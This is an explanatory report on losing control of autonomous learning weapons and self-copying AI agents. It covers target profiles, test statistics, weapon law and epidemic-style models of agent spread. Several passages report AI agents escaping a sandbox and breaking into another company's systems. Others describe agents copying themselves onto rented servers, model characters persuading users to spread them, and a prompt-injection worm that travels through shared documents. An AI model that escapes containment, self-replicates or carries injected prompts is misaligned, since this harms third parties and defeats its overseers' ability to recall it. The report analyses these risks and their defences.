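# Loss of control over learning weapons and self-spreading AI agents

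## What losing control of a weapon or an agent means

Loss of control means that the people responsible for a machine can no longer direct it, limit its effects or stop it. Engineers have long used the phrase for skidding cars and for aircraft that leave their flight path. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), people now also apply it to weapons that find and attack targets without a person choosing each one, and to software agents that carry out long tasks on computers and might copy themselves to other computers. Different people build these weapons and agents, and different laws apply to them, but the worry about both is much the same. A machine launched for one job in one place could harm people who had no say in launching it, and nobody would be able to call it back.

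### Weapons that select their own targets

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, calls a weapon autonomous if, once a person has activated it, it selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. The US military's policy uses almost identical wording, according to the Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* explains that the weapon's sensors measure properties such as heat, shape, speed or weight. The system compares the reading with a stored "target profile" and strikes if they match. The user therefore knows what sort of thing the weapon will hit, but not which one, or exactly where and when.

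Warships have carried a weapon of this kind, the Phalanx, since 1980. It is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that fires 4,500 rounds a minute at missiles and aircraft that have got past a ship's other defences. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), the gun searches for, tracks and shoots at targets on its own, then checks whether it has destroyed them. Sailors switch it on but need not approve each burst, though the ICRC notes that operators supervise guns like this and can cancel an attack.

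A weapon can meet the ICRC's definition without AI. A land mine does, since its sensor can be a pressure plate and its target profile a weight. Using AI is also not enough to make a weapon autonomous. Software that analyses images and recommends targets to an officer falls outside the definition because the officer still chooses. The drone guidance that Russian and Ukrainian forces now use routinely falls outside it too, because an operator picks the target and the software holds the aim for the last few seconds, even after jamming has cut the radio link. A drone that flew into the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 met the definition. The Hindustan Times reported that its operators had sent it to an area without designating a target and had left the software to find something in a category it had learned to recognise.

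Saying that a machine "decides" to attack can mislead. In the ICRC's view, a human always makes that decision by launching the weapon, and the machine then determines the details. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026) records that a United Nations group of government experts adopted a report on these weapons in September 2026. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chair explained that the group's working description depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. Anews reported that a review conference in November gave the experts two more years, so it is still undecided whether any rules built on that description will bind states.

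### Frozen systems and learning weapons

Machine learning makes software from examples instead of hand-written rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers feed a model large numbers of examples, and when it makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts its weights, which are the strengths of the connections between its simple processing units. Once training ends, the weights are a file of numbers, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model.

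In most AI systems the learning stops there. The system is then frozen, so it processes the ten-thousandth image with the same arithmetic as the first. A frozen target recogniser may still mistake a bus for a troop carrier, and it will probably repeat that mistake with similar buses in similar light until somebody retrains it. But the system people test is at least the same one that will fly.

A learning weapon is an autonomous weapon that keeps updating on new data after deployment, so its behaviour in the third week depends partly on what its sensors detected in the first two. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* contrasts this "continual learning" with static learning. For testers, the difficulty is that a certificate issued before launch may no longer describe the deployed weapon. The ICRC concludes that if a weapon's functioning can change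 after an attack has begun, the user cannot foresee its effects, and the weapon is then likely to be indiscriminate by nature, which the law of armed conflict forbids.

Retraining a weapon between missions is different from letting it learn in flight. A manufacturer who collects footage, retrains the model and loads the new weights every week produces a series of frozen systems that can each be tested before use, though they may not be. The public record so far contains more examples of this than of weapons that learn in flight. Homeland Security Newswire describes the autonomous strikes reported from Ukraine in 2026 as cases of humans giving up part of the targeting, and says they did not involve AI adapting to battlefield data.

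### Agents, and what it takes to copy one

A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. It becomes an agent when someone connects it to tools, so that it can plan and carry out many steps on computers by itself. The connecting software is called the harness, or "scaffolding" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It passes the model's output to a web browser or a command line, feeds the results back to the model, keeps notes, and repeats the cycle until the task is finished or someone stops it.

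Self-replication means that an agent sets up a working copy of itself on another machine. A fully independent copy needs the agent's weights and harness on a computer that can run them. The IADC Lexicon's *Worm* reproduces a US government definition of a worm as a self-contained program that copies itself across a network without human help. Worms are older and simpler than self-replicating agents, and they don't need AI. An agent that kept replicating from machine to machine would be a worm that contains a model, and it could try another way into a machine if the first one failed.

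Developers try to keep risky programs in a sandbox, which the US standards agency NIST describes in *Sandbox* as a restricted environment that blocks access to all but authorised resources. Sandboxes can fail, and the commentary *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (2026) reports that in 2026 two experimental OpenAI agents got out of one and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

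### Three failures under one name

Loss of control has no agreed definition. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, looked for one and found that in defence documents alone the term could refer to an adversary gaining control of a nuclear weapon, stolen information, or near misses in air combat. Definitions written for AI also disagree, partly because people conflate three failures that can each happen without the others: the system does something unintended; nobody can recall it (stop or disable it and all its copies); or it spreads to places that nobody chose.

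Suppose a navy launches a drone to circle over a strait for six hours and attack a certain class of missile boat, following the boat if it runs. The software matches a fishing boat to the target profile, and the drone sinks it. The operators order the drone home, and it returns. The attack was unintended, but recall worked and the drone was where they had sent it.

Suppose instead that a ceasefire begins an hour after launch, when jamming has already cut the radio link. The drone sinks a missile boat of the right class, in the strait, as designed. The only failure is that the operators could not recall it. Or suppose that a missile boat flees into a neutral neighbour's waters and the drone follows, as instructed. The operators notice its track and call it back before it fires. Here the only failure is one of place, because the navy never chose to send a weapon into that neighbour's airspace.

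The same distinction applies to a software agent that handles a hospital's billing. In one case, the agent deletes a year of invoices that it has classified as duplicates. Only one copy of the agent is running, on one machine, and it stops when a technician gives the command. The technician then restores the invoices from a backup.

In another version, the developer publishes the agent with its weights, and clinics download it. A year later the developer wants to withdraw it because of a licensing dispute. Every copy is doing its billing correctly, on a computer whose owner chose to install it, and the developer cannot switch any of them off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this impossibility of recall among the distinct problems of real models with downloadable weights.

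Or the hospital, facing a power cut, tells the agent to keep the service running on any machines it can reach, and the agent copies itself onto a partner firm's servers. The bills go out correctly and one command shuts down every copy, but the partner has been hosting a program it never agreed to run. As with the drone that followed the boat, nothing malfunctioned. People had given the system permission to move without thinking about where that might lead.

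The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a UN expert group's draft that preceded the group's 2026 report, also separates these failures. It asks states to reduce the risk of unintended engagements, to make sure they can deactivate a weapon in time, and to confine it to a defined perimeter. Each measure addresses a different problem, since a good off-switch doesn't improve target recognition, nor does a perimeter fix a broken radio. The draft also includes a measure against systems that significantly change their own mission parameters through real-time machine learning without human intervention.

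Most definitions of loss of control over AI concern whether people can recall the system. The European Union's code of practice, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is stricter, requiring that systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. Neither definition would cover the sinking of the fishing boat. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal arguably would, because its definition, as Stix and colleagues quote it, includes behaviour contrary to an operator's instructions. People who agree on the facts can therefore disagree about whether loss of control has already happened.

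It is worth keeping the failures apart because they multiply one another. Suppose a billing agent makes one harmful mistake a day. If somebody stops it after a day, on one machine, the cost is one mistake. If it runs for 30 days on 1,000 machines, the cost is 30,000. As a rough formula:

harm ≈ *r* × *T* × *n*

where *r* is the rate of harmful actions per copy, *T* the time until recall and *n* the number of copies. Failed recall stretches *T*, and spread raises *n*. The harmful actions need not be errors, since the drone that sank a missile boat after the ceasefire made none. The formula is crude. It treats every mistake as equally bad and holds the number of copies steady, when a spreading program's whole danger is that the number grows. But it does show why an ordinary defect, tolerable in one machine with a working off-switch, can become serious without getting any worse in itself. Stix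 and colleagues make a related distinction between the severity of an event, meaning how many people it affects and how badly, and its persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm.

People can lose control of an AI system by accident, even if the system has no hostile aims. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes adversarial loss of control, in which an AI system intentionally undermines human control, from accidental loss of control, which can happen, for example, when many systems interact too fast for people to oversee them. He argues for automatic circuit-breakers in accidental cases, because breaking the link between the systems ends the problem, and for escalating measures in adversarial cases, because the adversary adapts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also allows for both accidental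 and intentional loss of control, involving one system or many.

### Who counts as a third party

A third party is a person, organisation or state that neither takes part in the conflict nor chose to run the system. In the billing example, the patients and the partner firm are third parties. The clinics are not, because they chose to download the agent.

Some third parties are civilians living in a war zone. The drone at Zaporizhzhia was probably aimed at propane tanks at a petrol station, but it hit an apartment building and killed three civilians. To protect civilians, the law of armed conflict requires those who plan an attack to weigh the civilian harm they expect against the concrete and direct military advantage, and forbids the attack if the harm would be excessive. The ICRC interprets this harm to include any indirect harm that is reasonably foreseeable, however far away or long after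 the attack it occurs.

Other third parties are far from any fighting: a neutral state under a stray drone's flight path, a foreign company whose servers a program has copied itself onto, internet users whose bank or hospital goes offline. The ICRC's reading covers the civilians among them, since it sets no geographic limit, but it counts only foreseeable harm. The less predictable a system is, the less its users will be able to take into account, at launch, the harm it might do far away. The ICRC would address this by banning weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict. If the system is a company's agent, loose on the internet in peacetime, this body of law does not apply because there is no armed conflict.

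### The question and the evidence

Both kinds of machine have real benefits. A Phalanx gun can save a ship's crew from a missile, and agents already do useful work in software and customer service. It is hard, even in principle, to judge whether the harm to third parties exceeds these benefits, because the crew gains from the gun and a hospital gains from its agent, while a neutral neighbour or a partner firm may be harmed and gain nothing.

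Evidence about loss of control comes from several sources. Theory can identify the conditions under which a learning system becomes unpredictable or a self-copying program dies out, but not how often those conditions occur. Mines and computer worms have a long record of harming third parties, but they do not learn. Battlefield and accident reports cover autonomous weapons in real use, but often leave unclear what the software did and what a human did. Laboratory tests can measure whether an agent can copy itself in a setting researchers arranged, while the intrusions of 2026 took place on networks that nobody had prepared for the purpose. The results of simulations of automated forces depend on their builders' assumptions.

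That leaves the judgement of experts and states, which can quickly become outdated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on evidence published before December 2025, concluded that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control in its strict sense. The intrusions happened a few months later.

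## Why a weapon that keeps learning is hard to test and predict

Engineers judge a weapon's reliability by testing it many times and counting the failures. The count is useful only if the battlefield resembles the test range and the weapon hasn't changed since the tests. Any machine-learning system can fail when conditions change, even if it has stopped learning, but a weapon that keeps learning also changes after it is tested.

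### When the battlefield differs from the training data

An army can train a drone to recognise tanks by collecting thousands of pictures of tanks and thousands of other vehicles. Training settles on any pattern that separates the two groups. If most of the tank pictures come from a summer exercise and most of the others from winter roads, the software can use green grass to identify tanks as well as it could use a gun barrel. The engineers test the software on pictures they held back, but those come from the same collection, so software that relies on grass still gets an excellent score. When the drone later films a tractor in a meadow in June, the grass can lead the software to label it a tank with high confidence, since software of this kind usually has to choose among the categories it was built with.

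*Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, mentions an old and possibly apocryphal story about a tank recogniser that had really learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Researchers call the general problem distributional shift, which occurs when the data in use come from a different mix of situations than the data in training. The paper's example is a weapon sent to a place where it may attack any unidentified moving vehicle. When an ambulance or a bus full of civilians drives in, that rule no longer holds, and the weapon needs some way to detect this.

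Collecting more data helps, up to a point. *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (Hua, 2020) cites legal scholar Alan Schuller's estimate that covering every eventuality, even in a fairly stable environment, could take "impossibly" large data sets. Mathematical proof also has limited use. UNIDIR reported in 2016 that nobody could formally prove how a machine learning system would behave. Researchers have since proved narrow properties of some networks, but a proof needs an exact statement of what the software should do, and nobody has written one for "attack only lawful targets".

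### What changes when the weapon learns in use

An image-recognition system normally learns from pictures that people have labelled. Nobody labels pictures for a drone in flight, so a learning weapon needs another signal that it chose the right target. Its designers might use secondary explosions, because a target that explodes again after the strike probably held ammunition. Suppose the weapon hits an ammunition truck, detects a second explosion, and raises its scores for similar trucks. A few days later it mistakes a civilian fuel tanker for a military one. The fuel explodes, so the weapon records another success and raises its scores for tankers too. Every update works as the designers intended, but secondary explosions don't distinguish ammunition from civilian fuel, so each mistake makes the next one more likely.

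Some learning methods require the system to make mistakes. In reinforcement learning, as Hua describes it, a system tries different actions in its operating environment and adjusts itself according to the results. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way by playing against itself, where mistakes were harmless. A weapon learning by trial and error in the field would have to carry out attacks, including wrong ones, to learn which were right.

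Learning new things can also damage what a network has already learned. A network stores all its skills in the same weights, so an adjustment that improves its recognition of trucks in snow can worsen its recognition of ambulances in rain, especially if its recent data included no ambulances. When the damage is severe, engineers call it catastrophic forgetting. A test before launch cannot detect it, because the damage happens afterwards. If a hundred identical drones each learn from their own flights, an army will have a hundred different systems within weeks. The army could keep them alike by pooling what they learn, but then an error learned by one drone would reach all hundred at once.

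The enemy will try to influence what the weapon learns. Decoys and camouflage can also fool a system that no longer learns, but they don't change it. Deception can have a lasting effect on a learning weapon because, as Homeland Security Newswire points out, an adversary who distorts what the system observes can create weaknesses in how it adapts. For example, an army could paint a stripe on hundreds of plywood decoys. A weapon that learns from results might come to treat striped vehicles as worthless, and the army could then paint the stripe on its tanks, all without breaking into any computer. The weapon could attack unstriped civilian vehicles instead, and the army would have little reason to care.

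### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose a weapon has the same probability *p* of failing on every use, and that one use has no influence on the next. The probability of *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find out how bad the weapon could be and still pass, look for the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So:

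*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a weapon completes *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean trials, the bound is 0.1%, so an army that used the weapon 10,000 times could expect up to about 10 failures despite a perfect test record. A single failure in those 3,000 trials would raise the bound to about 0.16%. Testers would need 3 million clean trials to lower it to one in a million.

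The true failure rate may be far below the 0.1% bound, but the bound depends on the trials being independent and resembling real use. Weapon tests can easily break both assumptions. If testers fly 100 trials a day for 30 days, and the weather largely determines how each day goes, they have something closer to 30 independent trials than 3,000, and the bound rises to about 10%. Trials may also miss some of the conditions of real use. Suppose 90% of uses resemble the trials and have a failure rate of 0.1%, while the other 10% take place in untested conditions where the weapon fails 5% of the time. The overall failure rate is then 0.59%.

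An update undermines the evidence more directly, because *n* counts trials of one particular system, and the system with the new weights has had none. Engineers may reasonably believe that a small update leaves most behaviour unchanged, but that belief rests on their judgement of the update, not on the old trials. A tiny change in the weights can change the weapon's decision in any case that was close to the threshold. If an update alters the weapon's response in one case out of 200, and every altered response is wrong, the army could see 50 more failures in 10,000 uses. The 3,000 clean trials would not reveal this, since they recorded the old responses.

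If a weapon updates in flight, no version may last long enough to build up a record. Testers could instead treat a whole mission, learning included, as one trial. They would launch many copies, let each one learn, and count the missions in which something went wrong, and the 3/*n* rule would apply again. The method is sound, but if the weapon is meant to learn for six weeks, 3,000 trials means 3,000 six-week deployments, with somebody playing an inventive enemy in each. Even for cars, UNIDIR noted, Google wanted considerably more testing after its self-driving vehicles had covered two million kilometres on real roads.

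### Accidents in tightly linked systems

Testing a weapon by itself also misses accidents caused by interactions within a larger system. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another through connections that operators cannot see. Tight coupling leaves no slack between parts, so a fault in one reaches the next before anyone can step in. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators did not believe some of their instruments because the readings did not fit how they thought the plant could behave.

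UNIDIR expected at least some autonomous weapons to be complex and tightly coupled, or to sit inside larger systems that are. It also doubted the usual safeguard, a human operator who can step in. Automation often makes the operator's job harder, because someone who has been watching a machine has to understand what it is doing and correct it within seconds. Aircraft have crashed while the autopilot was working properly because the pilots were distracted or misunderstood what it was doing. People also tend to accept a computer's answer without looking for contrary evidence, a habit researchers call automation bias. Backup equipment doesn't reliably prevent accidents either, because it adds connections and can encourage people to take more risks.

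Learning makes a weapon harder for its operators to predict. They base their expectations on training and past missions, and the weapon's behavior may have changed since then.

Operators can prevent some accidents. UNIDIR credits the intuition of individual people with averting the use of nuclear weapons on more than one occasion. But it says operators also contribute to other accidents, so adding an operator does not prevent every accident.

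Supporters of a rival school, high reliability theory, are more hopeful. Aircraft carrier crews and air traffic controllers handle very dangerous technology with fewer accidents than one might expect, which these supporters credit to constant training, a preoccupation with failure and a habit of learning from small errors. UNIDIR questioned whether these practices could work for machines that operate largely away from human oversight. A commander may value radio silence over the ability to monitor a weapon, and may not want the weapon to be too predictable, since the enemy could exploit that.

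Perrow's theory is hard to refute, because a system that has run safely for thirty years may not have had its accident yet. The carriers' record suggests that good management can make accidents much rarer. But their crews practise on equipment that works the same way from week to week, while a learning weapon's behaviour would change.

### Effects that nobody can confine

The law of armed conflict forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. Hua cites the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, which called them "scarcely reconcilable" with the rules against indiscriminate harm because nobody can contain their destructive force "in either space or time".

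The ICRC holds that whoever activates an autonomous weapon must judge, at that moment, whether every strike it might carry out would be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole time it is active. If the weapon keeps learning after activation, its later strikes depend on data that do not exist yet, so the user cannot make that judgement. The ICRC therefore considers such a weapon probably unlawful.

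Learning weapons are only partly comparable to nuclear weapons. Fallout drifts with the wind, but a drone with a half-hour battery comes down within half an hour, whatever it has learned. Its users know roughly how far it can go but cannot foresee what it will hit on the way. The court's phrase better fits a machine that can wait for months or recharge itself.

Hua rejects the conclusion that learning weapons must be unlawful, and argues that human control can even make matters worse. In Hua's example, a learning weapon selects a target whose destruction would cause ten civilian casualties. A supervisor overrides it and chooses another target that looks more lawful but would cause more casualties. (The article prints "less than ten", but the argument only works with a higher number.) Hua therefore prefers Schuller's test, under which no human needs to approve or supervise individual strikes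 if it is reasonably predictable that the weapon will comply with the law. Hua would add a duty to make compliance as likely as feasible, and would have the weapon train with many different operators, because operators are also a source of unpredictability.

The example assumes that the weapon's choice was better. AlphaGo Zero's designers could check its strange moves because the rules of Go determine who wins, but a supervisor who sees a weapon choose a strange target has no comparable way to tell an insight from a malfunction. Calling a weapon "reasonably predictable" also requires some evidence about its failures, and updates in the field make that evidence much harder to obtain.

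### What reviewers must do after a change

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires member states that develop or acquire a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The ICRC interprets this to require a new review whenever a modification alters the weapon's function or effects, including when machine learning changes how it selects or engages targets.

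A state that retrains its weapons between missions can meet its duty to review them by checking the new weights before loading them. If a weapon changes in flight, the state must review it again but cannot do so at that point. It could try to review the learning process in advance, but the ICRC says reviewers must be able to anticipate how the weapon will operate, and they would struggle to do that for a weapon that keeps learning.

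The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its own policy, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires legal reviews and goes into more detail about testing. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still gave January 2023 as the date of the latest version. In June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, this put the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The deadline passed in early September, but no new text appears to be public as of early December 2026, so the 2023 version is the latest known.

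Under that version, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. Supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed ships from attack are exempt from this senior review. After any change to a weapon, testers must confirm that critical safety features have not degraded, and some changes may require new tests of the whole system. A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, targets, environment or expected countermeasures have changed so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them.

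These rules work well for a manufacturer that releases a new version twice a year, but not for a weapon that changes slightly every day. Each day's change may be too small to count as substantial, yet after three months the weapon may behave quite differently from the one officials approved. The directive has no separate rule for systems that learn in use. It does require tests to confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the algorithms on new data to correct unintended behaviour, so fast updating is one of its safety measures as well as a source of risk.

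The directive also sets no maximum failure rate. It calls for "sufficient confidence" and for reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", and leaves officials to develop minimum thresholds. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior reviews for urgent military need. The directive does not cover autonomous capabilities in cyberspace, so it would not apply to a military software agent that spread through networks.

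### Freezing, retesting and limiting the weapon

An army can address most of these problems in practice by freezing the system before each use, retesting every update, and limiting which parts of the weapon may learn and how long, where and against what it can operate.

Freezing the weights keeps the test record valid, but it stops the weapon from adapting, which was the appeal of learning. If the enemy changes its camouflage, a frozen recogniser will keep missing the new pattern until somebody retrains it. An enemy who captures one drone and finds a blind spot can exploit it in every other drone with the same weights. Freezing also doesn't prevent errors from distributional shift, such as the frozen recogniser mistaking a tractor for a tank.

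Retesting an updated drone restores the statistical evidence but takes many hours of flying. If one trial is a ten-minute flight, 3,000 trials take 500 hours, so an army that updates its drones every week would need to keep three of them in the air day and night just for testing. Replaying stored recordings through the new software takes far less time, but it works only if the engineers did not train the update on those recordings. It also cannot show how the drone would have flown, or what its camera would have picked up, if it had reacted differently. Simulators can show this, but only to the extent that they resemble the battlefield.

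The US military also faces pressure to move faster. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, revised US targeting doctrine warns that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems, although a Pentagon official insisted that a human remains in the loop for critical decisions. For weapons against drones, ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 order that legal reviews should take no more than ten days once reviewers have the information they need. The military services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. This rule is sensible for hardware that stays the same, but for software, much depends on whether officials count new weights as a material change.

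Limits on time and area reduce the harm a faulty weapon can do, whatever the fault. If a drone passes 50 civilian vehicles an hour and mistakes 0.1% of them for targets, it will make an average of 0.3 such mistakes in six hours (300 vehicles) and 0.025 in half an hour (25 vehicles). A small battery or a single warhead enforces a limit physically. A programmed boundary is more flexible, but the drone must be able to determine its position, and jamming can block its satellite navigation. The US directive requires a weapon that cannot finish an engagement within its intended time and area to stop or ask its operator for further input, but it cannot ask when the radio link is down. The ICRC wants weapons that users cannot switch off remotely to have a self-destruct or self-neutralising mechanism, with a backup that deactivates them. It adds that such features do not by themselves fulfil the duty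 to take precautions, because the user must still consider whether another weapon would endanger fewer civilians.

Restricting a weapon to certain types of target makes targets easier for the system to recognise and the legal judgement more stable. An incoming missile or a warship is a military target by nature and will still be one in an hour, but a truck or a bridge may change from civilian to military within hours, and a soldier who is wounded becomes a protected person within seconds. The drawback is that an army fighting in a town wants to attack trucks and soldiers.

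The least familiar remedy is to let only some parts of the weapon learn. Hua reports Schuller's view that a weapon needs to be predictable only in behaviour relevant to the law, and that designers can cap its destructive potential through programming and physical limits. For example, they could lock the target recogniser and let the drone learn to save battery power or fly in strong wind. This is probably the best compromise available, but the parts affect one another. A drone that learns to fly lower in high wind will photograph vehicles from angles that were rare in the recogniser's training data. Engineers could then no longer rely on earlier tests of the recogniser, even though it has not changed. They would have to limit the learned flight behaviour as well, or test it together with the recogniser.

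Theory cannot tell us how often such failures would occur. A weapon that completes 3,000 trials without failing could have a failure rate of 0.1% or zero. Perrow argues that accidents will happen, but not whether to expect one a year or one a century. Estimating the actual rate requires records of how often armies used a weapon, under which conditions, and how often it failed. Those records exist only if somebody monitors the weapon after deployment. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of them still at an early stage. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on three of the ten projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems once they were in use.

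## How self-copying agents could spread, and when they would die out

Nobody sets the number of copies of a self-copying agent, whereas an army knows how many drones it has launched, even if it cannot predict what they will hit. Harm is roughly harmful actions per copy × time until recall × number of copies, so it can grow as the agent copies itself. Diseases also spread without anyone setting the number of cases, and the arithmetic epidemiologists use for them applies to these agents too.

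### The reproduction number

The reproduction number, *R*, is the average number of new working copies that one copy makes before somebody removes it:

*R* = *a* × *s*

where *a* is the number of attempts a copy makes before removal and *s* is the chance that an attempt succeeds. Suppose an agent tries ten times a day to set up a copy on another machine, one attempt in 200 works, and owners or hosting companies delete each copy after 30 days. Each copy then makes 300 attempts, and *R* is 1.5. A thousand copies leave 1,500 successors, which leave 2,250, and the tenth generation has about 58,000. If *R* were 0.75, the thousand would leave 750, and the tenth generation would have about 56. A population grows on average when *R* is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1.

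A population's growth rate depends on the length of a generation as well as on *R*. With the 30-day lifetime, a population with an *R* of 1.5 doubles in three to four weeks, which gives defenders time to discuss a response. If a generation took an hour, the population would double in less than two hours.

Luck matters while there are only a few copies. If successes are rare and independent, the number of successors follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counting such events. With an *R* of 1.5, a copy has a 22% chance of leaving no successor at all. Call the probability that a line begun by one copy eventually dies out *q*. The line dies out only if the lines of all its successors do, which for *k* successors has probability *qᵏ*. Averaging over the Poisson distribution gives:

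*q* = e^(−*R*(1 − *q*))

For *R* = 1.5 the solution is about 0.42, so the line started by a single escaped copy has about a 42% chance of dying out without anyone doing anything unusual. About nine-tenths of these extinctions happen within four generations. But if ten copies start independent lines, the chance that all ten die out is 0.42¹⁰, or about 0.0002.

That tiny number assumes that the ten lines die out independently. If all ten copies rent their model from the same company, and the company has a 5% chance of noticing the first copies and closing the account, the chance that all ten lines die is at least 5%, about 250 times higher. The chance also rises if copies reproduce unevenly. If owners are equally likely to find a copy on any day, instead of always on day 30, a few long-lived copies leave many successors and most leave one or none. Even with *R* still at 1.5, the chance that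 one line dies out rises to 0.67, and the chance that all ten do rises to about 0.02.

If defenders find each copy after 15 days, the number of attempts halves to 150, *R* falls to 0.75, and extinction becomes certain because *q* = 1 is the only solution left. Any cut of more than a third in the attempts would have been enough, even without making any machine harder to break into.

Even when the agents are certain to die out, this can take a long time and leave defenders with many more copies to remove. If there were already 1,000 copies when the defenders sped up, those copies would produce about 3,000 more before the last one disappeared. People can also release new copies. If somebody releases ten every month, and each starts a line that averages four copies in total, defenders will have to remove about 40 copies a month for as long as the releases continue.

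A safeguard that looks strict can still leave agents above the threshold. In a simulation from *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026), each agent asked eight times for permission to launch another. No population escaped when an average of 0.9 requests per agent succeeded. When the average was 1.1, 21% of populations escaped, even though the approval system refused about 86% of requests.

### Copying the whole model

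People use "self-replication" to mean copying quite different things. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses the term only for a complete replica, including its weights and harness.

The largest part of what a self-copying agent must transfer is its model's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how the model behaves. A model with 500 billion weights takes up about a terabyte. Sending it would take nine days over an ordinary home connection that uploads 10 megabits a second, but little more than two hours over a gigabit link in a data centre. The receiving computer also needs enough graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which large models run, to hold the weights in memory.

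A full copy does not depend on any AI company once it is running. To stop it, somebody has to find the hardware and turn it off, or persuade the hosting company to. *The Closing Window* (2026), an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, points out that this may be unworkable if the weights are public and the model is small enough to run on an unmonitored computing cluster. If only a limited group had the weights, authorities might stop the weights from spreading further, but would find it extremely difficult to verify that nobody had kept a copy.

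### Copying only the instructions and memory

An agent that rents its model over the internet can copy itself without copying the model's weights. In the March 2026 essay *Personality Self-Replicators*, eggsyntax considers agents built on OpenClaw, a popular open-source harness. The files that distinguish one such agent from another, including its instructions and memory, total about 50 kilobytes of text, which takes a fraction of a second to upload. Anyone can download the harness itself.

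In the essay's harmless example, a woman tells her agent to make a copy of itself. While she sleeps, the agent rents a server through her account, installs the harness, transfers its files and starts the copy. The copy needs a cheap server, access to a model and money to pay for both. It becomes a problem if she stops watching it or if it moves to a host that no responsible person controls.

Eggsyntax identifies four main ways to stop such agents. Hosting companies can close the agent's server, model providers can refuse to serve the agent, financial companies can block its money, and security researchers can exploit flaws in the harness. The model provider probably has the most power, since one company can cut off thousands of copies at once if it can recognise them.

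Something like this has already happened, with humans doing the copying. *Persona self replication experiment*, an April 2026 post, describes how certain "awakened" characters of OpenAI's model GPT-4o spread in 2025 by convincing users to run particular prompts. OpenAI trained its models against them, rerouted suspicious conversations and finally removed GPT-4o from its chat interface. The post says this succeeded because OpenAI controlled the weights and hardware, was willing to train against the characters, and no other developer offered to host them.

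The post's experiment then tested whether such a character could be transferred to another model. With help from a more capable model and access to further training, the character directed the training of a fresh GPT-4o, and the original could not reliably tell its own answers from the new model's. The transfer to Llama, a model with downloadable weights, was much weaker when the researchers removed the written instructions. Because the researchers provided the tools and the access, the experiment is evidence that a character can be transferred, but not that it could spread unaided.

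### Passing a prompt between agents

A prompt can spread through agents that other people already run and pay for, so it needs no new servers or agents. The basic technique is prompt injection, in which a model treats text in a document or web page as an instruction, although the user never gave it.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested this in simulated workplaces and households where each person had a separate assistant. The assistants had private memories and could not talk to one another, but their users exchanged ordinary documents. The researchers put a prompt into one document. An assistant that read the prompt might save its instruction in memory and later write it into an unrelated document, passing it to the next assistant. In the main version, the assistant also sent its new documents through the attacker's server, which inserted a clean copy of the prompt.

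Defenders could block connections to unfamiliar servers, which would stop the main attack, or check instructions before an assistant saves them. An off-the-shelf classifier caught every infected memory from the main attack and wrongly flagged 4 of 24 harmless ones. Clearing an assistant's memory does not end the outbreak, because the infected documents are still circulating. In one run, a single document directly infected 14 assistants over 41 time steps.

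In the larger simulations, with 30 assistants each, those infected early passed the prompt to between 1.3 and 2.1 others on average. *R* fell below 1 as uninfected assistants ran out. Over the whole outbreak, 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, compared with roughly 40% under a Poisson distribution with a similar average. A real outbreak of this kind would therefore be more likely to die out early than the simple formula suggests, but a few widely read assistants could spread it far.

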